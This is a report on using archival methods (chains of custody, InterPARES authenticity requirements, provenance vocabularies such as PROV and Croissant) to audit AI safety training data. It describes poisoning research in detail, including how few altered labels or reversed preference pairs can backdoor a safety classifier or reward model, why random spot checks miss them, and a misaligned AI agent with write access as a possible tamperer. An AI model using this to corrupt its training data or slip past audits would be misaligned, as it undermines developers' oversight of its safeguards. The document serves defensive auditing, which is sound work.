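# Archival methods for establishing the authenticity and custody of AI safety training data

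## What safety training data is and what it means for a dataset to be authentic

Safety training data is the labelled text that AI developers use to teach a model what to block and what to prefer. They use it to train safety classifiers and reward models. A safety classifier classifies prompts and answers as harmful or not, so that harmful ones can be blocked. A reward model scores answers, and developers use its scores to train another model. Both learn from many thousands of small judgements, which pass through labelling firms, generator models, filtering scripts and storage accounts before training begins. Anyone who changed those judgements on the way could change what the model blocks or rewards.

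Archivists have a comparable problem, because they have to judge whether documents they did not make are what they purport to be. Their methods include documented chains of custody, metadata about origin, checks that a file has not changed, and diplomatic criticism, which judges a document by its form, wording, dates, persons and procedure. Whether an auditor could use these methods on safety training data depends first on what the data looks like and what "authentic" can mean for a file with tens of thousands of rows.

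### What the two models learn from

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system of classifiers that Anthropic built to guard its language models. One classifier checks the user's prompt. Another scores the answer as the model produces it, and the system stops the output if the score passes a threshold. In automated tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), the guarded model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from the classifiers, and so from the data used to train them.

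A training record for such a classifier can be very small. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor system, represents it as a text x with a label y, where y = 1 means the text contains harmful content the model should refuse. If the classifier assigns the text probability p of being harmful, the usual training loss is −log p when y = 1 and −log(1 − p) when y = 0. Changing the label from 1 to 0 therefore makes training lower p for that text and, to some degree, for similar texts.

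A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each record contains a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that once the reward model can score the quality of new answers, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

| Kind of record | Text | Judgement |
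|---|---|---|
| Classifier record | "Write a text message that looks as if it came from a bank and gets the reader to send their PIN." | harmful (y = 1) |
| Preference pair | "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I do?" | chosen: "Keep a diary of the noise and talk to your neighbour first." rejected: "Play loud music at their wall every night." |

The standard loss for one pair, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives it, is

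−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d) turns the gap d between the two scores into a probability that a labeller prefers the first answer. If the model already scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13, so the model has little left to learn from this pair. If the two fields are swapped, the gap becomes −2, σ(−2) is about 0.12, and the loss rises to 2.13. Training lowers the loss by raising the score of whichever answer is in the "chosen" field, so the swapped record trains the model to prefer the answer the labeller rejected. The swapped record also has a stronger effect on training, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap, σ(d) − 1, is −0.88 for it and −0.12 for the correct record, about seven times as steep.

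Preference pairs can be reversed without changing the prompts, the answers or any other part of the dataset file. The torchtune library reads the pairs from two columns, "chosen" and "rejected", and PyTorch documents a setting that maps other column names onto these two. Entering that mapping backwards would reverse every pair.

### How developers make the data

Older safety classifiers mostly learned from prompts that people collected and then labelled. Developers of several recent ones start from written rules. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a simple example, a rule that the model should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals. Sharma and colleagues gave rules of this kind to a "helpful-only" model, which had not been trained to refuse, and prompted it to write queries in every category the rules covered, then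 harmful and harmless answers to them. They used a second prompted model to filter out accidental refusals. They also translated and paraphrased the results to produce more examples, and outside contractors supplied further harmless material.

A short set of rules can produce a lot of data this way. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026), 10 invented users and 200 scenarios gave a theoretical maximum of 60,000 dialogues. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an openly released classifier, describes 46 rule files with 2,940 subcategories. Models used these files to generate most of the 1,259,451 records in the release. For each harmful prompt, the generator also wrote a harmless one on the same topic with similar vocabulary.

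In a pipeline like this, the label often exists before the prompt does, because the developer asks a model for a harmful prompt and labels whatever it returns "harmful". To check the label, the developer asks a model whether the text fits it. HaloGuard's developers use a model as a judge, which rewrites a prompt in place if it has drifted from its category. Where prompts come from older datasets, a model may relabel them. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes a pipeline that keeps a sample if the model's label matches the original and handles the rest through voting rounds and expert checks. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), the model Sonnet 5 supplies the training labels, a separate program checks the encoded policy clauses, and the developers keep both verdicts. They also warn that human review of their test sets does not establish the accuracy of the training labels.

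Preference data has moved the same way, though people still supply much of it. "The labeller" below may therefore be a person or a model, and some datasets use both. For example, NVIDIA's *Aegis AI Content Safety Dataset 2.0* has columns that give the source of each label, with values such as "human" and "llm_jury".

In the last step, developers remove refusals, malformed prompts and near-duplicates, which can leave far fewer samples than they began with. DT-Guard started with 1,918,565 raw samples and ended with 450,437 at prompt level and 361,460 at response level. Because large losses are ordinary, an auditor who finds records missing can conclude little without a list of the removals the developer ordered.

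### An invented dataset

The worked examples use one dataset, which is invented. A developer has written a labelling guideline, generated prompts from it with a model and removed near-duplicates. It has sent the remaining 33,000 prompts to an outside labelling firm in 66 batches of 500. Human labellers have IDs that begin with L, and the one model that also labels has the ID M-01. The finished dataset will train a safety classifier. Record 18,204 looks like this:

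| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "Write a text message that looks as if it came from a bank and gets the reader to send their PIN." |
| Label | harmful |
| Labeller ID | L-17 |
| Guideline version | 3.2 |
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:42 UTC |
| Batch | 37 |

Only the first two fields reach the classifier. The other four make the row a record in the archival sense. *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives* (Duranti, 2025) notes that archivists use "data" to mean the smallest meaningful units of information inside a record, while AI specialists use it for any organised body of information. A table containing only prompts and labels is data in the second sense. The question of authenticity does not apply to it because it has no stated origin.

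### Authentic, reliable, accurate

Archivists distinguish between several terms that people often use interchangeably. InterPARES, an international research project on preserving electronic records, defines an authentic record in its *Requirements for Assessing and Maintaining the Authenticity of Electronic Records* (2002) as one that "is what it purports to be and is free from tampering or corruption".

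Identity is the set of attributes that distinguish a record from every other: who made it, when, what matter it concerns, and how it connects with other records of the same activity. For record 18,204, these are the last four fields of the table. A record has integrity if it is complete and uncorrupted in its essential respects, even if its bits have changed. According to InterPARES, an authentic copy of an e-mail may be plain text as long as it keeps the names, date and content, whereas a copy of a map has to keep its colours.

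Someone has to decide which features of a training record are essential. Moving the example dataset from one file format to another does no harm, but tidying the spacing of its prompts might. HaloGuard's source pool has 210,396 records with deliberate surface changes, such as odd spacing, shifted capitals and look-alike characters, and a script that cleaned these up would delete what the records are meant to teach. The sensible rule for training data is therefore stricter than the one for e-mail, and treats every character of the prompt and the label as essential but not the layout of the file.

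Reliability is how far a record can be trusted as a statement of fact, which depends on who made it and how. A label from a trained person following a clear guideline is more reliable than one from a hurried person following a vague guideline. *The Protection of the Integrity of Electronic Records*, an article in the journal *Archivaria*, treats reliability and authenticity as separate requirements. Accuracy is narrower than reliability and concerns only whether the content is correct.

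Three variants of record 18,204 show that authenticity and accuracy are separate properties. In the first, L-17 misreads the prompt and marks it "harmless". The ID, time and batch are right and nobody changes the row afterwards, so the record is authentic even though its label is wrong. In the second, L-17 marks the prompt "harmful" and somebody later changes the label to "harmless", so the record is neither authentic nor accurate. These two rows are identical, so an auditor who has only the final file cannot tell an honest mistake from tampering. In the third, an engineer notices L-17's mistake and changes the label to "harmful" without leaving a note. The label is now correct, but the record is no longer authentic because it presents the engineer's judgement as L-17's. A dated note of the correction would fix this. HaloGuard's developers do something similar by keeping rejected and rewritten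 records in audit logs.

Asking L-17 would provide only weak evidence. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer under a heading that identified it as their choice. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. Expert labellers who can reread both answers may miss fewer swaps, since the participants saw only one answer at that point and had no stake in the texts. But the participants gave their justifications moments after choosing, whereas an auditor would ask L-17 months later.

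A dataset can be authentic and perfectly preserved but still have wrong labels, and this is common enough to matter. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, and people found the bug only by manual inspection, months after release. Wu's own participants agreed with the published labels of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference pairs, 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When HaloGuard's developers reviewed the harmful prompts that their classifier seemed to have missed, they concluded that most were mislabelled in the benchmarks.

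### The InterPARES requirements

InterPARES turned its definition into requirements that an archivist can check. According to InterPARES (2002), researchers developed two sets of requirements after carrying out over thirty case studies of electronic systems, including ones for accounting, patent grants and student registration. Set A, the benchmark requirements, concerns the records while their creator still holds them. The more of these requirements the creator has met, and the more fully, the stronger the presumption that the records are authentic. Set B, the baseline requirements, concerns the archive (the "preserver") that takes over the records and makes copies. The preserver must meet all of these requirements before it can vouch for a copy's authenticity.

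| Requirement | What the creator or preserver has to show |
|---|---|
| A.1 Record attributes | Each record has explicit, inseparable information on the persons, matter, dates, related records and attachments, and on the responsible offices, annotations and technical changes |
| A.2 Access privileges | The creator has defined and enforces who may create, modify, annotate, move or destroy records |
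| A.3 Loss and corruption | Working procedures prevent, discover and correct both |
| A.4 Media and technology | Working procedures preserve identity and integrity as media decay and technology changes |
| A.5 Documentary forms | The creator has fixed the form of the records that belong to each procedure |
| A.6 Authentication | Where law or the organisation requires it, rules settle which records need authentication, by whom and by what means |
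| A.7 Authoritative record | Where several copies exist, procedures identify the one that counts |
| A.8 Transfer of documentation | When records leave the live system, procedures settle which documentation goes with them |
| B.1 Controls over transfer, maintenance and reproduction | Custody is unbroken, security controls are in force and monitored, and copying leaves the content unchanged |
| B.2 Documentation of reproduction | The preserver has written down the date of copying, the person responsible, the relation of copy to original, the effects of copying and any known shortfall |
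| B.3 Archival description | The description of the whole body of records covers its context and the changes since creation |

The fit with training data is good in some places and poor in others. The "archival bond" in A.1, which ties a record to others from the same activity, corresponds to the batch number in the example dataset, or to the identifier that links 231,231 of HaloGuard's source records to a partner. The loss described in A.8 occurs in HaloGuard's release export, which drops the tags that show which surface changes a record went through.

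The persons in A.1 are harder to identify. InterPARES distinguishes the author, in whose name a record is issued, from the writer, who has the authority and capacity to put its content into words. Both must be legal persons, which M-01 is not. Duranti notes that under existing legal frameworks an AI system is not the author responsible for the actions that a record documents. The workable answer is to enter the labelling firm or the developer as author and to record the model, its version and its instructions alongside. Duranti's project calls this kind of information *paradata*, which covers the procedures and tools used to make a record and the people who used them. Duranti and Blanchette, in *The Authenticity of Electronic Records*, say that the project's first phase dealt mostly with records from administrative work, where a single patent grant may matter a great deal. An auditor of training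 data cares about the whole dataset, since a single record rarely matters much, and cannot read 33,000 rows as closely as an archivist reads a charter.

For a dataset the eleven requirements reduce to seven questions:

1. Who or what made each record, when, under which guideline version and in which batch? (A.1)
2. Who could add, change or delete records at each stage, and is there a log of who did? (A.2)
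3. Would anyone notice a loss or a corruption, and could they restore the earlier state? (A.3, A.4)
4. Does each record have the form that the labelling procedure prescribes? (A.5)
5. Which copy is the authoritative one, and who has vouched for it by what means? (A.6, A.7)
6. Is every handover documented, and did the documentation travel with the data? (A.8, B.1)
7. What did each conversion, filter or copy change, and where did someone write it down? (B.2, B.3)

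None of the seven asks whether a label is right.

### Four faults

A dataset can go wrong in four ways, each requiring different evidence. One is *alteration*, a change to a record after it was made, such as changing the label of record 18,204 from "harmful" to "harmless". The record loses its integrity, and comparing it with an earlier copy would reveal the change.

*Insertion* adds records that did not come from the procedure they purport to come from. If 50 rows carry L-17's ID but L-17 never saw them, their identity is false, and there is no earlier version to compare them with. Arena, a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, has flagged a similar problem in its preference data, bot and adversarial activity, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports work with 10,000 such examples. Those votes did pass through the site's normal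 procedure, but they were not the honest human preferences they purported to be.

*Removal or substitution* cannot be detected by checking records one at a time. If someone removes every prompt about bank fraud, each remaining row still has its identity and its integrity. Such checks also cannot show that the whole file has been replaced with another. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* shows how alike two files can be. It describes a set of 155,577 human-labelled preference pairs and a second set with the same prompts and answers, but with an AI judge's labels in place of the human ones. This is legitimate in research, but a confused file name would be enough for someone to train a reward model on the wrong set. A dataset is therefore authentic if its records are authentic and it holds all the records it purports to hold and no others. InterPARES provides for this in B.3,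 where the archival description serves as a "collective attestation" of the records and their relationships.

*Falsity at origin* means that the data was false when it was created, as with the honest mistake of L-17, the UltraFeedback bug, or a labeller who lies from the start. It does not affect the data's authenticity. Poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to make a model misbehave, can take any of the four forms, and archival methods help least against the last.

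### Custody and examination

Archivists accept a document as authentic on either of two grounds. The first is custody, meaning that responsible people have held the document without a break since it was made. The British archivist Hilary Jenkinson made this idea central to the profession. The second is examination of the document itself, which scholars of medieval charters developed into diplomatics. InterPARES uses both. It calls the first a *presumption* of authenticity, inferred from how the creator made and kept the records. Because anyone with access can change electronic records, InterPARES says that presuming them authentic requires supporting evidence. When that evidence is weak, it turns to *verification*, which includes comparing the records with copies kept elsewhere or with a register of incoming and outgoing records, analysing the text, studying audit trails, and hearing from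 a trusted third party.

For record 18,204, custody evidence would be the labelling firm's access log and a receipt for batch 37. To examine the record, the auditor would check whether L-17 was at work at 10:42 on 14 May, whether version 3.2 of the guideline existed by then, and whether the firm's own copy has the same label. If the developer kept no logs, the auditor can rely only on examination, which reveals less when a model wrote the prompts because, as HaloGuard's developers observe, freely generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform in style.

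## How few altered records it takes, and why spot checks miss them

An auditor without logs would probably open the file and read some of the rows. How useful this is depends on how many rows were altered, and experiments suggest that a few dozen or a few hundred can be enough to poison a model. In the figures below, "altered" records include inserted ones, because several of the experiments added records to a clean set without changing the existing ones.

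### The number needed to change a model

Earlier work on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of mostly public text, assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If an attack's success depended on that share, large datasets would be safer, because most people could not plant enough text to make up 0.1% of one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

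At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The behaviour in this test was low-stakes. The models wrote meaningless text when the input contained a particular feature, and wrote normally otherwise. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and notes that earlier studies found it harder to make a model bypass its safeguards than to make it write nonsense. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives later safety training. In a smaller experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean data slowly weakened it.

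Their experiment with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, used data closer to safety training data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, on datasets in which some records taught it to comply with harmful requests when the backdoor feature was present. They varied the number of clean records from 1,000 to 100,000, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned records. They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

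Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* that adding about 32 records to a training set of roughly 8,000 to 33,000 was enough to poison a safety classifier. Fixed robustness tests could miss the change, though human testers might catch it. The researchers suggest that AI companies restrict internal access to the data.

An auditor can use 32 for planning, but it isn't a threshold below which data is safe, and the number of altered records needed varies widely between settings. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on sets of 10,000 records to classify the sentiment of tweets. In two of their set-ups, 100 altered records produced a backdoor that worked at least 99% of the time, while in three others, 200 produced one that worked less than 8% of the time. They ran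 each configuration only once, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

### Preference data

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed that it is feasible to poison the preference pairs from which a reward model learns. *PoisonBench* (Fu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for this kind of tampering, showed the same and also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. But Souly and colleagues point out that such studies often reported the share of poisoned data rather than the number of records, and that none tested how the result changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. There is therefore no figure for preference pairs that corresponds to the 32 for classifiers.

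A result from October 2026 gives less cause for alarm, at least for DPO. Wu and colleagues trained two models on HH-RLHF pairs, 10% of them altered so that the chosen answer expressed an unsolicited negative opinion. Training raised the share of altered pairs in which the model gave the chosen answer the higher probability from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia-2.8B, and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. On new prompts about the same topic, however, Pythia expressed the opinion in only 30% of its answers and Qwen in 7%, up from 1% for both. These results also come from single runs.

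Wu and colleagues think the form of the loss may explain the gap. DPO rewards a model for giving the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, even if both probabilities are tiny. A model that gives the chosen answer a probability of one in a million and the rejected answer one in a billion is 1,000 times more likely to write the chosen answer, but will still almost never write it. When the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning instead, on other tasks, the unwanted behaviour appeared in 82% to 100% of new cases.

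This is less reassuring for reward models. Developers use only a reward model's scores, and the two DPO models learned the altered preference almost completely. Wu and colleagues measured that preference on the training pairs and did not train a separate reward model, so their experiment does not show how far it would spread to pairs the model had not seen.

### The odds of a spot check

Suppose a dataset has N records, of which k are altered, and the auditor reads n of them, chosen at random. Any one altered record stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. The chance that all k stay out is therefore about

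(1 − n/N)^k

For the example dataset, with N = 33,000, k = 32 and n = 100, the chance of missing every altered record is about (1 − 100/33,000)^32, or 0.91, so the auditor has about a 9% chance of finding at least one. The exact chance of missing them all is very slightly lower, because the auditor never draws the same record twice.

| Records inspected | Chance of finding at least one, if the reviewer recognises every altered record | Chance if the reviewer recognises half of them |
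|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9% | 5% |
| 330 (1% of the set) | 28% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% |
| 2,950 | 95% | 77% |
| 5,900 | over 99% | 95% |

At a minute per record, 2,950 records take about 49 hours to read.

Election auditors use the same arithmetic to decide how many precincts to recount by hand. *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (Rivest, 2006) gives a short formula for 95% confidence, N(1 − e^(−3/k)), which comes to about 2,950 here as well. The 3 comes from the 5% chance of failure the auditor accepts, since e^−3 is almost exactly 5%. A later paper, *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit* (Aslam, Popa and Rivest), turns this into a rule of thumb that the sample should be large enough to contain about three bad items on average.

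Under that rule, the size of the dataset does not matter if the altered *share* is fixed. An auditor checking whether 1% of records were altered needs to sample about 300, whether the dataset has 30,000 records or 3 million. Aslam and colleagues compare this to looking for black grains in well-mixed white sand, where a handful is enough whether the sand fills a cup or covers a beach. Spot checks therefore work well against large-scale tampering. If somebody had altered 10% of the example dataset, a random sample of 30 records would have a 96% chance of including at least one altered record.

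The poisoning experiments suggest instead that a fixed *number* of altered records can do harm, so the sample has to grow with the dataset. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 32 altered records, an auditor must read about 9% of the set, whatever its size. That is about 715 records out of 8,000, and it would be about 113,000 of HaloGuard's 1,259,451 if 32 could still do harm in a set that large. The experiments did not test sets of that size; Bowers and colleagues stopped at about 33,000 records, and Souly and colleagues stopped at 100,000 in their fine-tuning runs. A rule such as "check 1% of every dataset" gives only a 28% chance of finding at least one of 32. Aslam and colleagues make the same objection to fixed percentages in election audits.

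The auditor also has to draw records at random from the whole file. In the example dataset, 3,000 records drawn this way have about a 95% chance of including at least one of 32 altered records, whether those are scattered or all in one batch. Reading six complete batches, also 3,000 records, would be more convenient and would work about as well if the altered records were scattered. But if one person had altered all 32 in a single batch, the auditor would have to pick that batch to find any of them, and the chance of that is 6 in 66, or 9%.

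All of this assumes that the reviewer will recognise an altered record when reading it. Aslam and colleagues explicitly assume a test that is never wrong. That is roughly fair in an election, because the auditor can compare the electronic total with a hand count of paper ballots, but a reviewer who reads "harmless" beside a prompt has nothing comparable to check that label against.

If the reviewer recognises each altered record with probability r, the chance of missing all of them becomes (1 − rn/N)^k. With r = 0.5, the auditor needs to read about 5,900 records for a 95% chance of catching at least one, twice as many as with perfect recognition. With r = 0.1, the number rises to about 29,500, nearly the whole dataset. If r is below about 0.09, even reading every record does not give a 95% chance. The formula assumes that each recognition is independent, which probably overstates the chance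 of detection. Altered records made by one person for one purpose may resemble each other, and a reviewer who misses the first would then tend to miss the rest.

I know of no good reason to expect a high r.

Wu and colleagues tried two automatic filters, which flagged few of the altered records. Human reviewers would work from the same text.

Finding every altered record is also much harder than finding one. A reviewer with r = 0.5 who read all 33,000 rows would almost certainly find at least one of the 32 altered records, but would miss about 16 of them.

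### Honest mistakes in the sample

Ordinary labelling errors make the sample harder to interpret. Suppose honest mistakes affect 1% of the labels in the example dataset, which is low compared with UltraFeedback's error rate. A sample of 2,950 would then contain about 30 honest mistakes and about three altered records. Even a reviewer who found all 33 wrong labels could not tell from the rows which three someone had altered.

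Election auditors face this problem too. Aslam and colleagues cite New Hampshire recounts in which machine and hand counts typically differed by 0.5% to 1.0%, and they note that most discrepancies have innocent causes. When an auditor finds one, officials investigate how it arose. Investigating a discrepancy in a training record requires custody evidence. If the firm's copy of record 18,204 has "harmful" and the developer's file has "harmless", somebody changed the label after the firm delivered it. If both have "harmless", L-17 more likely made a mistake, though a dishonest labeller would leave the same evidence.

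### Who could change the data

Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting any chosen document into a model's training data, rather than the number of poisoned documents needed. This is a fair point about text from the web, but it offers little reassurance about safety data, to which several people and programs have routine access. A labeller who handles one batch of 500 records in the example dataset has access to more than 15 times as many as the 32 in the classifier experiments.

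| Who | What they could reach in the example dataset | What evidence about its history could show |
|---|---|---|
| An insider at the developer | All 33,000 records, once the firm has returned them | Differences from the firm's copy; entries in the access log |
| The labelling firm or one of its labellers | The labels in the batches they handle | Who labelled what and when; a second labeller's verdict on the same prompt |
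| An outside contributor | Nothing yet, but any ready-made records the developer adds later | Which rows came from that source, so that the auditor can examine them together |
| An AI agent with write access | The labels from M-01, and any file its scripts can edit | Changes logged under the agent's own ID |

Bowers and colleagues name two possible attackers, a human insider and a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of tampering with web text. Wu and colleagues consider suppliers who publish a dataset that raises a model's test scores, which gives developers a reason to adopt it. Concern about outside data extends beyond safety models. *Trained to betray*, by Microsoft security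 researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), warns that poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to carry out malicious actions.

### Why an audit needs the history as well

Anthropic describes poisoning as somewhat favourable to defenders, because the defender can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen which records to poison. Going by the sampling figures, an auditor gets little of that advantage from reading a few hundred rows, and much more from comparing the file with an earlier copy. A program can compare all 33,000 labels with the labelling firm's copy in seconds. It will find a single changed label as reliably as 32, and the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the label looks suspicious. Batch counts help detect removed records. If the firm returned 500 records for batch 37 and the file holds 468, someone has to account for the other 32.

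These comparisons work only if the person who altered the data, such as an insider, could not also alter the copy or the log to match. They also cannot detect a label that was false from the start. To find those labels, the auditor still has to read records, but can use their history to do so more efficiently, for example by drawing a separate sample for each labeller. If L-17 labelled 500 records and 32 of them are deliberately wrong, about 45 random records from that group give a 95% chance of including at least one of the wrong ones, whereas a sample from the full dataset would need 2,950 records for the same chance.

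Neither kind of evidence is enough to determine how the trained model will behave. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, notes that signatures, hashes and lineage records improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model is safe.

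## What dataset documentation records today and what it leaves out

An auditor tracing a dataset's history will usually start with whatever documentation its makers published. Since about 2018, AI researchers and standards bodies have designed several forms for this documentation, some of which draw openly on archival practice. Those forms borrow mostly from how archivists select and describe material, and much less from how they authenticate it.

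### What machine learning borrowed from archives

In *Lessons from Archives*, Jo and Gebru (2020) compared archives with data collection in machine learning, which some researchers then called a "wild west". Their lessons cover consent, inclusivity, power, transparency, and ethics and privacy. Many of them concern institutions. Archives have full-time curators, mission statements that define what they collect, codes of conduct with panels that hear complaints, and consortia in which small archives share costs. Jo and Gebru wanted dataset makers to adopt versions of all of these.

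Jo and Gebru's case study was WebText, the text on which OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2. OpenAI collected its 8 million documents by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement for the collection and listed groups whose English it probably underrepresented. They also noted that OpenAI had not published the times of day or days of the week when it collected the pages. The case study examines what the collection represents, but does not address whether the documents stayed unchanged between download and training.

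Jo and Gebru mention authenticity twice, both times briefly. They list it with privacy, inclusivity and rarity among the traditional concerns of archives, and remark that it should inform machine learning too. They mention it again when describing how the Hoover Archives decide what to take in. Staff there derive a collecting policy from a mission statement, then appraise each group of sources for the authenticity of their provenance, their rarity and their value to future generations. They may still discard items while indexing them.

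One of the recommendations would still help an auditor. Jo and Gebru advise dataset makers to record what they add and exclude, and to have several people supervise the process at several levels. For the example dataset, the auditor would then have a list of the near-duplicates that the developer removed, and more than one person could confirm it. Jo and Gebru thought such layers of review were unheard of in machine learning, and conceded that full-time staff and careful records become expensive for large datasets.

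In 2024 Desai and colleagues applied another archival idea, appraisal, to pretraining text. Appraisal means deciding what to keep, as a developer does when filtering out pages with toxic language. Appraisal has little to do with tampering. A safety dataset could lack prompts about bank fraud because nobody thought of them, even if every row is authentic.

Jo and Gebru also matched archival practices with machine learning practices. They paired archival consortia with data trusts, for example, and appraisal records with datasheets, the best-known form of dataset documentation. None of their pairs covers what InterPARES calls verification.

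### Forms that the makers fill in

A datasheet is a list of questions about a dataset, answered in free text. A data statement is a similar form for language data. A data card summarizes a dataset under fixed headings, such as intended uses and related documents. The dataset's makers normally fill in all three.

*PASS* (2021), a set of images without people in them, has a published datasheet. It describes downloading about 17 million images and removing corrupted and single-colour ones. It also records that the makers keep a copy of the originals. An auditor could request that copy and compare it with the published set, but would have to take the makers' word that nobody had changed the copy since the download.

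A datasheet can stay the same after someone alters the data it describes. Suppose the developer of the example dataset describes the labelling firm, the batches and the guideline correctly, and an insider then changes 32 labels. None of the answers in the datasheet would change, and the developer would still believe all of them.

Scoring the answers doesn't help with this. *AI Data Development* (2025) describes a scorecard that rates a dataset from −1 to 1 on each item. One item, useful to an auditor, gives 1 if the makers keep the raw data alongside the processed version and −1 if they keep only the processed version. Another gives −1 for a large loss of data during processing. Large losses are ordinary in safety data, and a developer who removes duplicates thoroughly would score worse on this item than one who leaves them in. The scores come from an intake form, so they too would stay the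 same if somebody later changed 32 labels.

Makers also fill in the forms carelessly. *Data Cards* (2022), which draws on work with over 18 people who produced such cards, reports that many copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of using the blank template. The copies contained identical but inaccurate answers, and errors in the original card spread to the cards copied from it. Each new card had two reviewers, who were deliberately chosen from people unfamiliar with the dataset. Such reviewers are well placed to judge whether a card is readable but poorly placed to judge whether it is true, because they can't recognise an answer that belongs to a different dataset.

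On Hugging Face, a public site where developers share models and datasets, many makers did less than that. For *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), researchers collected data cards that people had written and found most of them incomplete and hard to read. To get enough usable examples, they selected 300 by word count and number of sections. They hoped to generate cards automatically from a dataset's paper and code repository. This would fill the gaps, but a generated card repeats what the makers wrote elsewhere, so it gives an auditor no independent evidence.

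Both findings are old for this field, and practice may have improved. Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026), in *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, still write that provenance for image datasets is usually unavailable, though they rely on a 2022 article for this. More importantly for tampering, they add that a data card describes the dataset as a whole and doesn't record where a single item came from or what happened to it.

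One proposal is to write each image's provenance into the image file. This comes close to the InterPARES requirement that information about a record be inseparable from it, and it avoids the common problem of losing a separate text file. The demonstration used one generated picture and stored the generator's version, the prompt, the random seed and the date, all typed in by hand. The picture shows two dogs in a park, but its stored name is "image_of_person". The error is harmless in a demonstration, but it shows that embedded provenance can be wrong from the start.

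Vonderhaar and colleagues leave protection against tampering to future work and suggest encrypting the provenance. Encryption mainly keeps outsiders from reading data, but an auditor needs to read the provenance and lacks a way to detect changes to it. Hashes and signatures meet that need more directly.

In some projects, outsiders trace a dataset's history. The best known is the Data Provenance Initiative, which researches the sources and licences of training data. It focuses on legal questions, especially who holds the rights to a dataset. Developers need that information before they use the data, but it doesn't show whether anyone has altered the labels.

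### A vocabulary for provenance

Prose answers are hard for software to check, so newer schemes use fixed terms. Many of these terms come from *PROV-DM*, a general model of provenance from W3C, which sets web standards. *PROV-DM* describes a thing's history through entities (the thing itself), activities (what happened to it) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible for either).

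For record 18,204, the terms would apply like this:

| PROV term | In the example dataset |
|---|---|
| Entity | The label "harmful" on record 18,204 |
| Activity | The labelling of batch 37, with a start and an end time |
| Agent | L-17 |
| "was generated by" | Links the label to the labelling of batch 37 |
| "was attributed to" | Links the label to L-17 |
| "was derived from" | Links the developer's finished file to the firm's batch files |

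The PROV model works well for recording honest corrections. The engineer who corrected L-17's mistaken "harmless" label would create a second label, derived from L-17's and attributed to the engineer. The record would keep both judgements, each attributed to whoever made it.

PROV can also record the provenance of provenance statements by grouping them in what W3C calls a bundle, a named set that can have its own author and date. A statement that L-17 made a label is decent evidence if the labelling firm wrote it on the day of the labelling. If the developer's script wrote it three months later, it may only repeat what was in the file by then, and an auditor should give it less weight.

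A PROV record can be correctly written and still be false. Someone who inserts 50 false rows under L-17's ID can write correct PROV that attributes all 50 to L-17, and a program that checks the grammar will accept it.

### Croissant 1.1

Croissant, a format for describing datasets to machine-learning software, is the most detailed of the new schemes for AI data. A Croissant file accompanies the data and gives a program what it needs to find the files, read their columns and load them. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, published version 1.1 in January 2026 as the *Croissant Format Specification*.

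A valid description needs a name, a description, a licence, a web address, a creator, a publication date and a list of the files. MLCommons only recommends adding a version number and the date of the last change. Provenance is optional too, but a maker who wants to record it can do so in great detail, using PROV's terms at four levels:

- for the whole dataset, such as the older dataset it derives from
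- for a file, such as the web crawl that produced it
- for a column, such as the program that generated all the labels in it
- for a single value, such as the person who gave one label

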